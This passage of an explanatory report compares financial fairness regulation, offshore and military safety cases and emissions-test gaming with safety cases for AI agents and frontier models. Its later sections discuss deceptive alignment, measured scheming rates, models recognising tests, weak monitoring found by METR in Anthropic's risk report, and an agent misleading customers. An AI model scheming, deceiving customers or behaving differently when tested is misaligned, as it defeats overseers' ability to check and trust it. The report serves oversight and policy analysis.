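| March 2007 | Staff, plans and processes for fair treatment across a substantial part of the business | Share that met it: major retail 93%, medium-sized retail 87%, wholesale 74%, small firms 41% |
| March 2008 | Information that could test whether they were treating customers fairly | 13% of the 96 larger firms assessed met it on time |
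| December 2008 | Consistently fair treatment of customers | The FSA dropped its planned report |

The FSA presented the 2007 results as a sign of growing commitment among senior managers. A year later only 13% of firms passed, but both the test and the sample had changed, so the fall doesn't show that firms had become less fair. Most firms could produce plans, but few could yet measure what happened to their customers. The 13% had shown only that they could measure fairness, and the FSA thought about 80% of the sample could still meet the December deadline. In November, the FSA (2008) moved the programme into ordinary supervision and cancelled its report on that deadline, so it never published how many firms met the deadline's test, which mattered most to customers.

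The FSA's *Treating customers fairly* (2008), its report on the March 2008 deadline, explains why firms failed. Many had confused process with outcomes. For example, they measured how quickly they answered complaints rather than whether the answers were fair. Others relied on satisfaction surveys. Some surveys asked whether the branch was clean, or whether staff had explained all the risks, which customers were unlikely to know. As Black notes, a customer could be satisfied with an unsuitable product because financial products are hard to judge. The firms that did best had stated clearly how fair treatment would affect bonuses, and their senior managers took an active part.

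### Northern Rock and the retreat from pure principles

While the FSA was examining how retail firms treated their customers, it was paying little attention to the soundness of Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that relied heavily on wholesale money markets for funding. Lending in those markets largely stopped in August 2007, and in September depositors queued to withdraw their savings. The FSA's internal auditors then reviewed how it had supervised the bank.

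*The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports that FSA supervisors were supposed to keep in "close and continuous" contact with Northern Rock but held only eight such meetings with it between January 2005 and 9 August 2007. None took place in 2005, one in 2006, and five of the seven in 2007 fell on a single day. Britain's five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings each over the same part of 2007. Until February 2007, the teams supervising Northern Rock dealt mainly with insurers. Northern Rock was also the only firm in the FSA's "high impact" category without a programme for reducing its risks.

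The auditors concluded that the FSA's framework was sound and that supervisors had applied it badly. In a March 2008 press release, *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*, the FSA said that its board still supported "outcomes-focused, more principles-based regulation" and that better supervision would not necessarily have saved the bank.

Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman later that year, saw a more fundamental problem. According to Black, he told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that regulators had placed too much faith in markets correcting themselves. Supervisors had checked that banks had the right procedures and reporting lines but left managers to decide whether the business made sense. Politicians had also pressed the FSA to regulate more lightly, partly because London was competing with New York for business.

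None of this follows from writing rules broadly. The FSA based its fairness programme on one Principle and supervised it very intrusively. Black suggests that the FSA may not have been principles-based enough, because it never applied the same approach to the soundness of banks. Detailed rules did not do particularly well in the crisis either. The international capital rules were long and technical, and let large banks use their own models to calculate risk.

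The type of rule still matters, because a broad duty depends more on good supervision than a precise one does. A strict limit on short-term borrowing might have restrained Northern Rock even though supervisors met the bank only eight times in two and a half years. A general duty to manage risk adequately could do little unless someone questioned the bank's own view of what was adequate.

In a March 2009 speech, the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, called the idea of regulating by principles alone "illusory", partly because European law required rules and partly because some areas, such as the soundness of banks, needed them. He also warned that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles." The law firm Katten quotes the speech in its briefing *FSA Chief Executive Signals Regulatory Sea Change*.

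The FSA now preferred the label "outcomes-focused regulation" but kept the eleven Principles. Supervision changed more. The FSA planned to hire 280 more supervisors and specialists, increasing its supervisory capacity by about 30%. They would judge managers' decisions before the consequences became visible. To check how firms treated customers, Sants preferred branch visits and mystery shopping over detailed reviews of firms' high-level management reports.

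### Payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) was the largest test of whether regulators could enforce a broad duty. It was meant to cover loan repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost their job. Lenders sold it widely alongside loans and credit cards, often to people who could never have claimed on it or didn't know they had bought it.

The FSA's 2008 progress report described an early case in which a firm had not required its advisers to gather enough information to judge whether the insurance suited a customer. Senior managers received reports with too little detail to reveal the problem, and the firm could not show from its records that its sales had been suitable. A firm in that position can't prove that it treated its customers fairly and will struggle to work out whom to compensate.

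In August 2010 the FSA told firms handling complaints about past PPI sales to consider the Principles as well as the detailed rules on selling insurance, and to look for other customers who might have suffered in the same way. The British Bankers' Association, the banks' trade body, challenged this in the High Court. It argued that a firm could not owe compensation for breaching a broad Principle when specific rules covered the sale. It also pointed out that customers had no right to sue for breach of a Principle.

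The court rejected the challenge in April 2011, in *R (British Bankers' Association) v Financial Services Authority*, holding that the Principles applied alongside the specific rules and could require more than those rules did. The bar on lawsuits did not prevent the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' disputes with financial firms, from considering the Principles when deciding what was fair and reasonable. The FSA could therefore tell firms to consider the Principles too. The banks did not appeal.

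The FCA reports that firms paid £38.3 billion in PPI redress from January 2011 onwards. This showed that a broad duty could be expensive, even for firms that believed they had followed the detailed rules. But enforcement was slow. The FSA began regulating insurance sales in January 2005, and that September the charity Citizens Advice formally complained about PPI to the Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's consumer protection authority. The court ruled more than five years later, and customers, some of whom had bought their policies in the 1990s, could submit new complaints until August 2019.

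Banks complained that the FSA was judging old sales by new standards. Black describes the same accusation in an earlier scandal over private pensions, when regulators used broad requirements about suitable advice to order a review of sales they had left unchallenged for years. Those regulators had enough determination and political support to press ahead. Without such support, broad duties are more vulnerable than precise ones, because a firm can always argue that it read the duty differently.

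### The Consumer Duty

The Consumer Duty, the FCA's successor to Treating Customers Fairly, took effect on 31 July 2023 for products still on sale and a year later for closed ones. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers in four areas: products and services, price and value, customers' understanding, and support. As with the old Principles, customers can't sue for a breach, but they can complain to the ombudsman.

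The main advance is that firms must monitor the outcomes their customers receive, investigate poor ones, act on them, and be able to show that they have done so. Each firm's governing body must receive an annual report on the results and any action they require. The senior managers regime supports these duties.

The FCA's reviews suggest that many firms still have trouble providing the kind of evidence the FSA wanted in 2008. An early review of 20 larger insurance firms found that they focused too much on whether they had completed their processes. According to Mondaq's *FCA publishes Consumer Duty outcomes review*, firms would report whether product reviews were overdue but not what the reviews had found. The FCA's *Consumer Duty board reports* covers the first annual reports from 180 firms. The regulator told boards not to "rubber stamp" these reports, some of which appeared to come almost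 entirely from compliance teams, according to Health & Protection's *FCA critical of ‘rubber stamped’ Consumer Duty board reports*.

The second year's reports were better. Pearson, the FCA's head of consumer policy, writes in *FCA Year 2 Consumer Duty Board reports* that firms had improved but needed to make more progress. Financial Planning Today's *More progress needed on Consumer Duty* reports that the FCA found some monitoring "weak".

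The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (July 2026) gives the most detailed findings, drawing on board reports, requests for information and a survey of 56 firms. Some firms used activity, such as the number of reviews completed, as a measure of results. Many set thresholds for complaints or other indicators but did not clearly explain why crossing them meant that customers were doing badly. Others agreed remedies without checking that they worked. One firm promised to improve its customer support, but later evidence showed that it was still passing customers between staff. The FCA doesn't say what share of firms had each weakness, so its findings can't show whether these problems have become rarer since 2008.

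Stronger firms acted on the evidence they gathered. One, which sold high-risk products, examined the applicants it had rejected and found that some of its marketing channels attracted many people with too little income or savings, so it ended its arrangements with two paid marketing partners. Another introduced in-app chat and later used AI to direct customers to the right team. Its average first response time fell from 22 hours to under two minutes, and average resolution time fell from four days to under three hours. The FCA presents this as good practice, and the change probably helped customers who had struggled to reach anyone. But these figures measure speed, and the FSA had warned in 2008 that a prompt answer to a complaint isn't necessarily a fair one.

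In February 2025 the FCA dropped its expectation that every board appoint a "champion" for the Duty. It has since planned a consultation on how the rules apply when several firms help to create and sell a product, a question that also affects banks that buy agents from outside suppliers.

### What a duty of fairness would mean for the refund agent

A bank subject to the Consumer Duty needs to do more than tell its refund agent to be fair. If a customer writes, "You've charged me twice," without saying when or for what, the agent could refuse the complaint as incomplete, ask for details, or search the account for duplicate charges. The bank needs to decide which response fairness requires, record its reasons and test the agent's behaviour on real complaints. In a complaints department, staff and managers often settle such questions by talking to each other. With an agent, somebody has to settle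 them in advance or have the agent pass doubtful cases to a person.

Automation also concentrates the risk of misinterpreting a principle. If the agent refuses incomplete complaints and the regulator objects two years later, the bank will have handled 2.4 million complaints under that policy. Even if the policy affected only 1% of them, 24,000 customers might have a claim. However, if the bank had kept the original complaints, the account data and each version of the agent's instructions, it would be better placed than many sellers of PPI, because it could search for everyone the policy had affected without waiting for them to complain again.

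Good records would also let the FCA treat compensation and punishment separately. Customers who lost money because a bank misread a principle should get it back, even if the mistake was reasonable. A fine should depend on whether the bank considered how the principle applied, watched the results and corrected the agent once it had reason to. If every misreading brought a heavy fine, banks would ask the FCA for a list of approved answers. Suppliers would build that list into their products, and the agents would apply it even to customers whose circumstances it didn't fit.

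Small firms may need such a list anyway. Only 41% of them met the first fairness deadline, compared with 93% of major retail firms. A small lender that buys in an agent may also be unable to see or change how that agent makes decisions. The regulator could confirm industry guidance for common situations, as the FSA did, on condition that lenders still check a sample of the agent's refusals and correct any mistakes.

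Every firm needs that sample of refusals, because figures on speed and satisfaction don't show whether the refusals were correct. A dashboard might accurately show that the agent answers 99% of complaints within a minute and that 92% of customers are satisfied, even if the agent has wrongly refused thousands of refunds. Customers who don't know the bank owes them money may be content with a quick and polite refusal. The regulator could also submit its own test complaints, as Sants proposed with mystery shoppers. Testing an agent that answers in seconds would be much cheaper than testing branch staff, but it would only work if the agent couldn't recognise the tests.

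## How firms prove safety under goal-setting industrial law

The FSA had to show that Citigroup was at fault to fine it for its bond trades. Under British workplace safety law, by contrast, once a prosecutor has shown that people were in danger, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more to protect them. Companies that run offshore platforms, nuclear sites and large chemical works must also justify their precautions in writing before they start operating.

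### Robens and the 1974 Act

By 1970 Britain had nine main groups of workplace safety statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations under them. That year the government asked Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, to lead a review. His committee reported in 1972 that there was too much law. Much of it covered physical details such as guards on machines, and its volume encouraged people to think of safety as the inspectors' job. The committee wanted the main responsibility to lie with "those who create the risks and those who work with them".

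Robens was an awkward choice to make this argument. He was running the Coal Board in 1966 when one of its waste tips slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them children. Critics of his report also doubted that employers and workers shared as much interest in safety as it assumed, since employers pay for the precautions and workers suffer the injuries.

Parliament adopted most of the approach in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The Act requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and to protect other people its work might endanger. A new regulator, now called the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), enforces this duty and approves codes of practice that explain how to meet it. These codes carry more weight than the industry guidance the FSA confirmed. If a prosecutor shows that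 a company ignored a relevant part of a code, the court will convict unless the company proves that it met the duty another way.

### What counts as reasonably practicable

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Coal Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every roadway in its mines. Lord Justice Asquith said that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may decline to act only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Coal Board lost because it had not shown this for the roadway that collapsed.

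This test is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose, with invented figures, that a platform has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a fire that would kill ten people, and that it will run for another 20 years. A wall that eliminated the risk would save 0.02 lives on average. If the regulator values each life saved at £2 million, the wall is worth £40,000. An ordinary analysis would reject a wall costing £100,000, but the gross disproportion test would probably require it, because the cost is only two and a half times the benefit.

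HSE has never fixed the multiple of the benefit at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, but it expects a higher multiple where the risk is greater. It treats some risks as intolerable regardless of the cost of reducing them. For workers, the usual limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year. In practice, most companies follow recognised good practice for their industry instead of doing these calculations, and HSE usually accepts this. As in finance, guidance makes a broad duty more specific.

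Section 40 of the Act makes the accused company prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. In *R v Chargot* (2008), which followed the death of a worker whose dumper truck overturned, the House of Lords held that the employer's duty is to achieve a result. The prosecution had to prove that the employer had exposed workers to a real risk, but it did not have to identify what the employer should have done differently.

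Under a similar rule for the refund agent, the FCA would not have to find the fault in the model. It would have to show only that the agent had wrongly refused valid claims, and the bank would then have to prove that preventing this would have been grossly disproportionate. This seems fair when the bank chose the agent and holds the records. However, a rule about who must prove what in court applies only after something has gone wrong.

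### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fire on the North Sea platform Piper Alpha killed 167 men. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance that day and sealed the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. The night shift did not know the valve was missing, and started the pump when the platform's other one failed. Gas condensate leaked out and exploded. Two neighbouring platforms went on pumping into the shared pipelines, and within the hour the fire had burst a large gas pipeline. Many of the crew gathered in the accommodation block to wait for helicopters that could not land, and smoke killed most of them.

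Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found that the platform's work permit system, through which the night shift should have learned about the missing valve, had been failing for some time. Managers at Occidental, the company that ran the platform, had assumed the system worked because nobody reported problems. They had also received a warning about the danger of a prolonged gas fire but considered one too unlikely to plan for.

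Cullen's 1990 report recommended replacing many of the detailed equipment rules in offshore law with goals, moving offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), and requiring a safety case for every installation. The government accepted all 106 recommendations. Under regulations made in 1992, a company had to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident and show how it controlled the risk. After a transition that ended in 1995, it could not legally run a platform unless HSE had accepted its safety case.

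*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

### A safety case from claim to revision

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is a trustworthy fact, such as a test result. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The following example, with invented details, shows how one part of an offshore safety case might develop.

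| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Claim | If gas ignites anywhere on the platform, everyone who reaches the accommodation block can shelter there for an hour and then leave by lifeboat. |
| Argument | An hour is long enough because the crew need 10 minutes to reach the block and 30 to launch the boats. The block will last that long because its walls resist the largest likely fire, and dampers close the air intakes before smoke gets in. |
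| Evidence | Timed drills, including some at night; fire tests on the wall panels; calculations of how long each pipe could feed a fire; test records for the dampers. |
| Regulator's review | HSE's engineers notice that the fire calculations assume the pipeline valves close within 30 seconds. They ask for the test records, which show that one valve took four minutes. The company replaces the valve and repeats the test, and HSE accepts the case. |
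| Revision | Two years later the company wants to connect a new gas field, which could feed a fire for longer. It must revise the case, and HSE must accept the revision, before any gas flows. |

A list of test results lacks an argument for how the results support the claim. Perfect damper tests would not show that the crew could survive, because the fire might burn through the walls first. When the company explains how each fact supports the claim, the reviewer can challenge a specific point, in this example the assumption about the valves.

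Once HSE accepts a safety case, the company must follow the procedures it describes and thoroughly review the case at least every five years. HSE's acceptance doesn't certify that the platform is safe, and the company remains responsible if the argument in the safety case proves wrong.

### Whether safety cases reduced accidents

No disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened in British waters since the 1992 regulations. That is encouraging but weak evidence that safety cases work, because such disasters were already rare. British companies had been producing oil or gas offshore for about 20 years when Piper Alpha exploded. If such disasters happened once every 20 years on average and the regulations had no effect, there would still be an 18% chance of seeing none in the 34 years since.

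Gas and oil leaks are more useful to count because they are common and serious ones can lead to explosions. HSE's figures show that the more serious leaks fell by roughly half between the late 1990s and the late 2000s. They reached a low of 61 in 2008/09 and then rose to 85 a year later. If nothing had changed on the platforms, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in 20.

The long decline is probably real, but it is hard to say how much of it safety cases caused. HSE's database of leaks began in October 1992, so there are no comparable figures from before the regulations. Even a before-and-after comparison could not separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes. After Piper Alpha, the government ordered companies to fit emergency valves to pipelines, and HSE took over inspection in 1991. In the 2000s, HSE ran campaigns aimed specifically at leaks, and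 production was falling.

Comparing countries avoids some of these problems. The American commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster found that, between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places. This suggests regulation or working culture made a difference. But Norway, one of the main European producers, relied on broad goals and supervision and did not require regulators to accept a British-style safety case. Most deaths in such figures also come from falls, lifting and transport, so they are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

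The evidence on the 1974 Act has the same limits. Deaths among employees fell from 651 in 1974 to fewer than 150 a year by the 2010s, but they had been falling before the Act. Britain also closed nearly all its coal mines and much of its heavy industry over that time. Goal-setting law is compatible with large improvements in safety, but the evidence does not show how much of the improvement came from writing safety cases.

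An accepted safety case can also describe a platform as being in better condition than it is. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected nearly 100 offshore installations and found that companies varied widely in how well they maintained the equipment their safety cases depended on.

### The Nimrod safety case

The best-documented failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct. A Ministry of Defence team and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed the aircraft's safety case the year before, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

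In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that "missed the key dangers". It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave concluded that preparing it with proper care would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

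The Nimrod safety case failed because nearly everybody involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was "safe anyway" and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left open more than 40% of the hazards it had listed, left another 30% unclassified, and did not make the scale of this clear to the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ supported the work without having read the reports. The ministry's team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and classified the danger from the hot duct as tolerable.

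The 30-year record was also weaker evidence than it looked. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* explains that the design flaws behind the fire entered the aircraft in 1969, 1979 and 1989. Flights before 1989 had therefore tested a different design, one without the permanent system for refuelling in the air. Earlier incidents should have alerted the people responsible, but people who assume an aircraft is safe tend to treat a leak as a repair job. A bank could make the same mistake by citing two years without a scandal as evidence that its refund agent is safe, even though it had replaced the model six times.

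Spending more might not have helped. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that consultants charged more than £3 million for a second Nimrod safety case. It also quotes Cullen's later complaint that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

### The critics and their answers

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the Nimrod failure reflected a weakness in safety cases themselves, because people who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She proposed that safety analysts should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. She also noted that there was little careful research on whether safety cases work. That same year the American lawyer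 Rena Steinzor argued against importing the offshore regime into the United States, partly because the documents were not public and American regulators lacked the staff and expertise to challenge them.

Defenders usually reply that these are faults of bad safety cases. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep the method but rename the document a "risk case", which he thought would encourage its authors to look for danger. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but later decided against risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argues that besides the document, the regime needs a general legal duty, workforce involvement and a regulator competent enough to reject a weak argument. Other researchers have built Leveson's advice into the method by making authors record each serious objection alongside their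 answer to it.

Hopkins's reply is persuasive about Nimrod, where the independent adviser did not do its job. But blaming every failure on bad practice does little to help a regulator that cannot tell a good safety case from a bad one in advance. NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined a dozen proposed methods for calculating how much confidence an argument deserves and found in 2017 that all of them could give implausible results. For now, the main protection is a reviewer with enough knowledge, time and independence to look for hazards the safety case has missed.

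### A safety case for the refund agent

Suppose the FCA asked the bank for a safety case before the bank launched the refund agent. One claim might be that the agent can't pay out more than £250,000 in a day, whatever goes wrong with the model. The bank would argue that every refund passes through a payment gateway that keeps its own running total, that the agent can't alter or bypass the gateway, and that the gateway stops all payments if it can't determine the total. As evidence, the bank could list every account with access to the payment system, send hundreds of simultaneous requests when the total was just below the limit, and disconnect the gateway's database to check that payments stopped.

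A reviewer assigned to break this argument might find that the agent can also issue shopping vouchers through the marketing department's software. The bank would then have to remove that tool or count vouchers towards the limit. After that, the claim would be well supported until somebody changed the gateway or gave the agent another tool, and either change should reopen the case. The claim doesn't depend on understanding the model, so an update from the developer would leave it intact.

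A claim that the agent never misleads a customer into dropping a valid complaint is much harder to support. The bank could review 3,000 conversations and find nothing wrong, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or 100 customers a month. More importantly, the bank cannot justify "never" from the sample, because it does not know how the developer trained the model or why the model should be honest in a conversation unlike those reviewed. Lee and colleagues add that suppliers can change a model without notice, so the bank may not be running the version it reviewed.

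The bank could replace the claim with one it can support, and should not use more test results to hide this gap. For example, it could claim that separate software searches the account of every customer who drops a complaint and sends any apparent duplicate charge to a member of staff within 30 days. The agent might still mislead people, but the bank would find many of those who lost money that way. The FCA could then apply the gross disproportion test to the remaining risk by asking whether checking other kinds of charge would cost vastly more than customers stood to lose.

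### Safety cases for frontier AI

In about 2024, AI researchers began to adapt safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety policies, and Britain's AI Security Institute started a research programme on them. The proposed cases mostly concern catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or acting against its developer's wishes.

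Lee and colleagues explain why the older method does not transfer easily to AI. Aircraft engineers build to a specification and can analyse how each part might fail, whereas AI developers discover much of what a model can do after training it. Developers often have no correct answer against which to judge a model's behaviour, so they argue that the model is no worse than some existing system, which may never have had a safety assessment. Lee and colleagues propose software that would update a safety case after each round of tests, a separate tool for the regulator to check it, and a public-sector registry of past versions.

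Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, make the more basic objection that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" but left out much of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start a safety case at the design stage and maintain it until the system is retired. Frontier AI safety cases mostly address whether a finished model is safe to release, and rely on tests for dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues say an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests without a crash are only part of the evidence. They also criticise a published template in which a claim that a model poses no new risk of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

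Feakins and colleagues think this narrow version of the safety case has misled other critics. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has said that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they distort how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues objected that a developer needs only one convincing case and can then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk and that the work continues after release. They are right about how safety cases are meant to work, but the Nimrod team was also supposed to work that way, and what it actually did matches Greenblatt's worry fairly closely.

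Their alternative starts with the claim that a frontier system will not lead to a catastrophe, then divides that claim by hazard. One hazard is "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. For each hazard, the developer must give evidence from training, release and later use. This evidence would expose decisions that a release test misses, such as leaving dangerous biology papers in the training data.

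AI developers cannot yet explain which training decisions make a model honest in the way an aircraft engineer can explain why a stronger fan blade survives hitting a bird. Feakins and colleagues cite a training method that, according to OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research, cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. But OpenAI and Apollo measured that drop by testing the trained model, so this evidence about training still depends on the tests.

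The gross disproportion test also works badly here. As Feakins and colleagues note, if a disaster could end humanity, its severity looks infinite. If the harm is infinite, no precaution is ever grossly disproportionate, and a developer could never justify releasing anything. "As low as reasonably practicable" therefore doesn't seem to help with this problem, although they suggest it does. A regulator would need something like HSE's upper limit on tolerable risk and a way to estimate whether a model exceeded it.

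### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has come closest to testing the method in practice. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), the company argued that its models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. In *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a commentator said this was the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model.

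Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument in eight numbered claims. Some concern ability, such as the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong skills that they could use covertly. Others concern monitoring and other safeguards, or misalignment, which means that a model has aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models are severely misaligned across many situations without the company knowing, citing its experience with earlier models and how it trained these ones and tested their behaviour. The report also lists reasons the argument might fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Overall, it rates the risk as low, up from "very low" in the previous report.

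METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

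So METR accepted the conclusion without accepting much of the argument for it. An offshore regulator would find this unsatisfactory, because the conclusion depends on one strong argument and will stop being true if that argument no longer holds. It is as if HSE doubted a platform's walls and valves but agreed that it was safe because the gas pressure was still low, when the company planned to raise the pressure every few months. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar verdict on the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

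Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing, as the offshore inspections found. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the coverage of software meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and retroactively raised its rating of that risk. A safety argument that relied on that software would have been wrong during the gap.

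METR had much less power over Anthropic than HSE has over a platform. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. An unfavourable verdict would not have obliged the company to withdraw a model. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the company's current safety policy dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

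It is also unclear what standard a stronger reviewer would apply. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing AI safety cases is premature because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence so that outsiders can work out better standards. METR's review gives a practical reason to agree. Anthropic left examples out of its public report that appeared in the internal one, and after reading them METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

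## How firms and models can pass the test and miss the goal

A safety case, a fairness report and a 98% target all need evidence from tests or records. The firm under review usually knows roughly what the regulator will look at, so it can improve the evidence without improving the result. This is called gaming, which means satisfying the measure a regulator uses to enforce a rule while defeating the rule's purpose. Some gaming is fraud, but much of it is legal. With AI agents, a test can also mislead the regulator when nobody at the firm has tried to game it.

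### How gaming works

Suppose, with invented figures, that the refund agent pays the correct refund to 95% of customers with valid claims, and the regulator will soon test whether it reaches 98%. The bank could clean up its account data and add a second check on refusals, which would cost £600,000 and raise the true rate to 98%. Or it could spend £50,000 tuning the agent on the kinds of complaint in last year's test. The score would reach 98%, but most customers would see no improvement. An outcome-based rule leaves the method to the bank, so it allows both options unless it explicitly excludes one.

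The bank has more reason to choose the cheaper method when more depends on the result, but the method works only if the bank can predict the test. American air pollution monitoring shows both effects. Many official monitors ran once every six days, on a schedule the government published in advance. The economist Eric Zou used satellite data to show in *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) that the air was dirtier on days when the monitors were off. The difference came mainly from periods of high pollution, when a city was most at risk of breaching the legal limit.

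A measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

A firm can also miss the goal without gaming the test, because the regulator left something out of the measure. Cary Coglianese calls this "tunnel vision" in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review. American medicine bottles had to pass a test of whether children could open them. Many adults couldn't open them either, so they left the caps off, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to add a test with adults.

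### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the nitrogen oxide limit in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times as much on the road. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in the cars detected an emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test.

The software could easily recognise the test. The car stood on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds, so the wheels turned but the steering wheel hardly moved. The EPA's notice of violation listed steering position, speed, running time and air pressure among the signals the software used. Running the emissions controls at full strength all the time would have used more fuel or more of the fluid that cleans the exhaust, and buyers would have noticed either one.

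Outside researchers alerted regulators to this. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits researchers at West Virginia University, who worked with the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation and measured emissions on the road in 2014. One of their two Volkswagens exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and the other by 5 to 20 times, although both passed in California's laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California retested them and found emissions still too high. The company admitted what it had done only when the regulators refused to approve its next models. By then it had evaded the limit for about seven years.

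The EPA had earlier accused makers of heavy truck engines of something similar. Their engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and load. The agency alleged that the engines' computers changed the fuel settings after a period on the road. The manufacturers denied installing "defeat devices", the legal term for equipment that weakens pollution controls outside the test, but settled in 1998 for $83 million, according to Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*.

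In The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese concludes that performance-based regulation "can only be as good as a regulator's ability to monitor outcomes", though he still thinks governments should sometimes use it. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, adds that how well it works depends heavily on how a regulator defines the outcome and who has to prove compliance.

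The Volkswagen case is stronger evidence about monitoring than about whether rules should set outcomes or prescribe methods. American law already specifically banned defeat devices. If it had also required every diesel car to carry a particular catalyst, the same software could have turned the catalyst down outside the laboratory, so detecting the cheating would have required measuring a car's emissions on the road under either kind of rule.

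### Official and real fuel consumption in Europe

European carmakers created a similar gap between laboratory and road emissions, largely within the rules. The International Council on Clean Transportation compared official figures with records of real fuel use from drivers and leasing companies. In 2001, new cars emitted about 8% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the test. In 2017, the gap was about 39%.

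By then, manufacturers had more reason to report low emissions. In 2009 the EU adopted limits on the average emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, and many governments taxed cars according to their official figure. The test procedure was old and allowed many tolerances. A manufacturer could test at a favourable temperature with hard tyres and a fully charged battery, then declare a figure up to 4% below the one it had measured. Part of the gap had other causes, such as the test being run with the air conditioning off.

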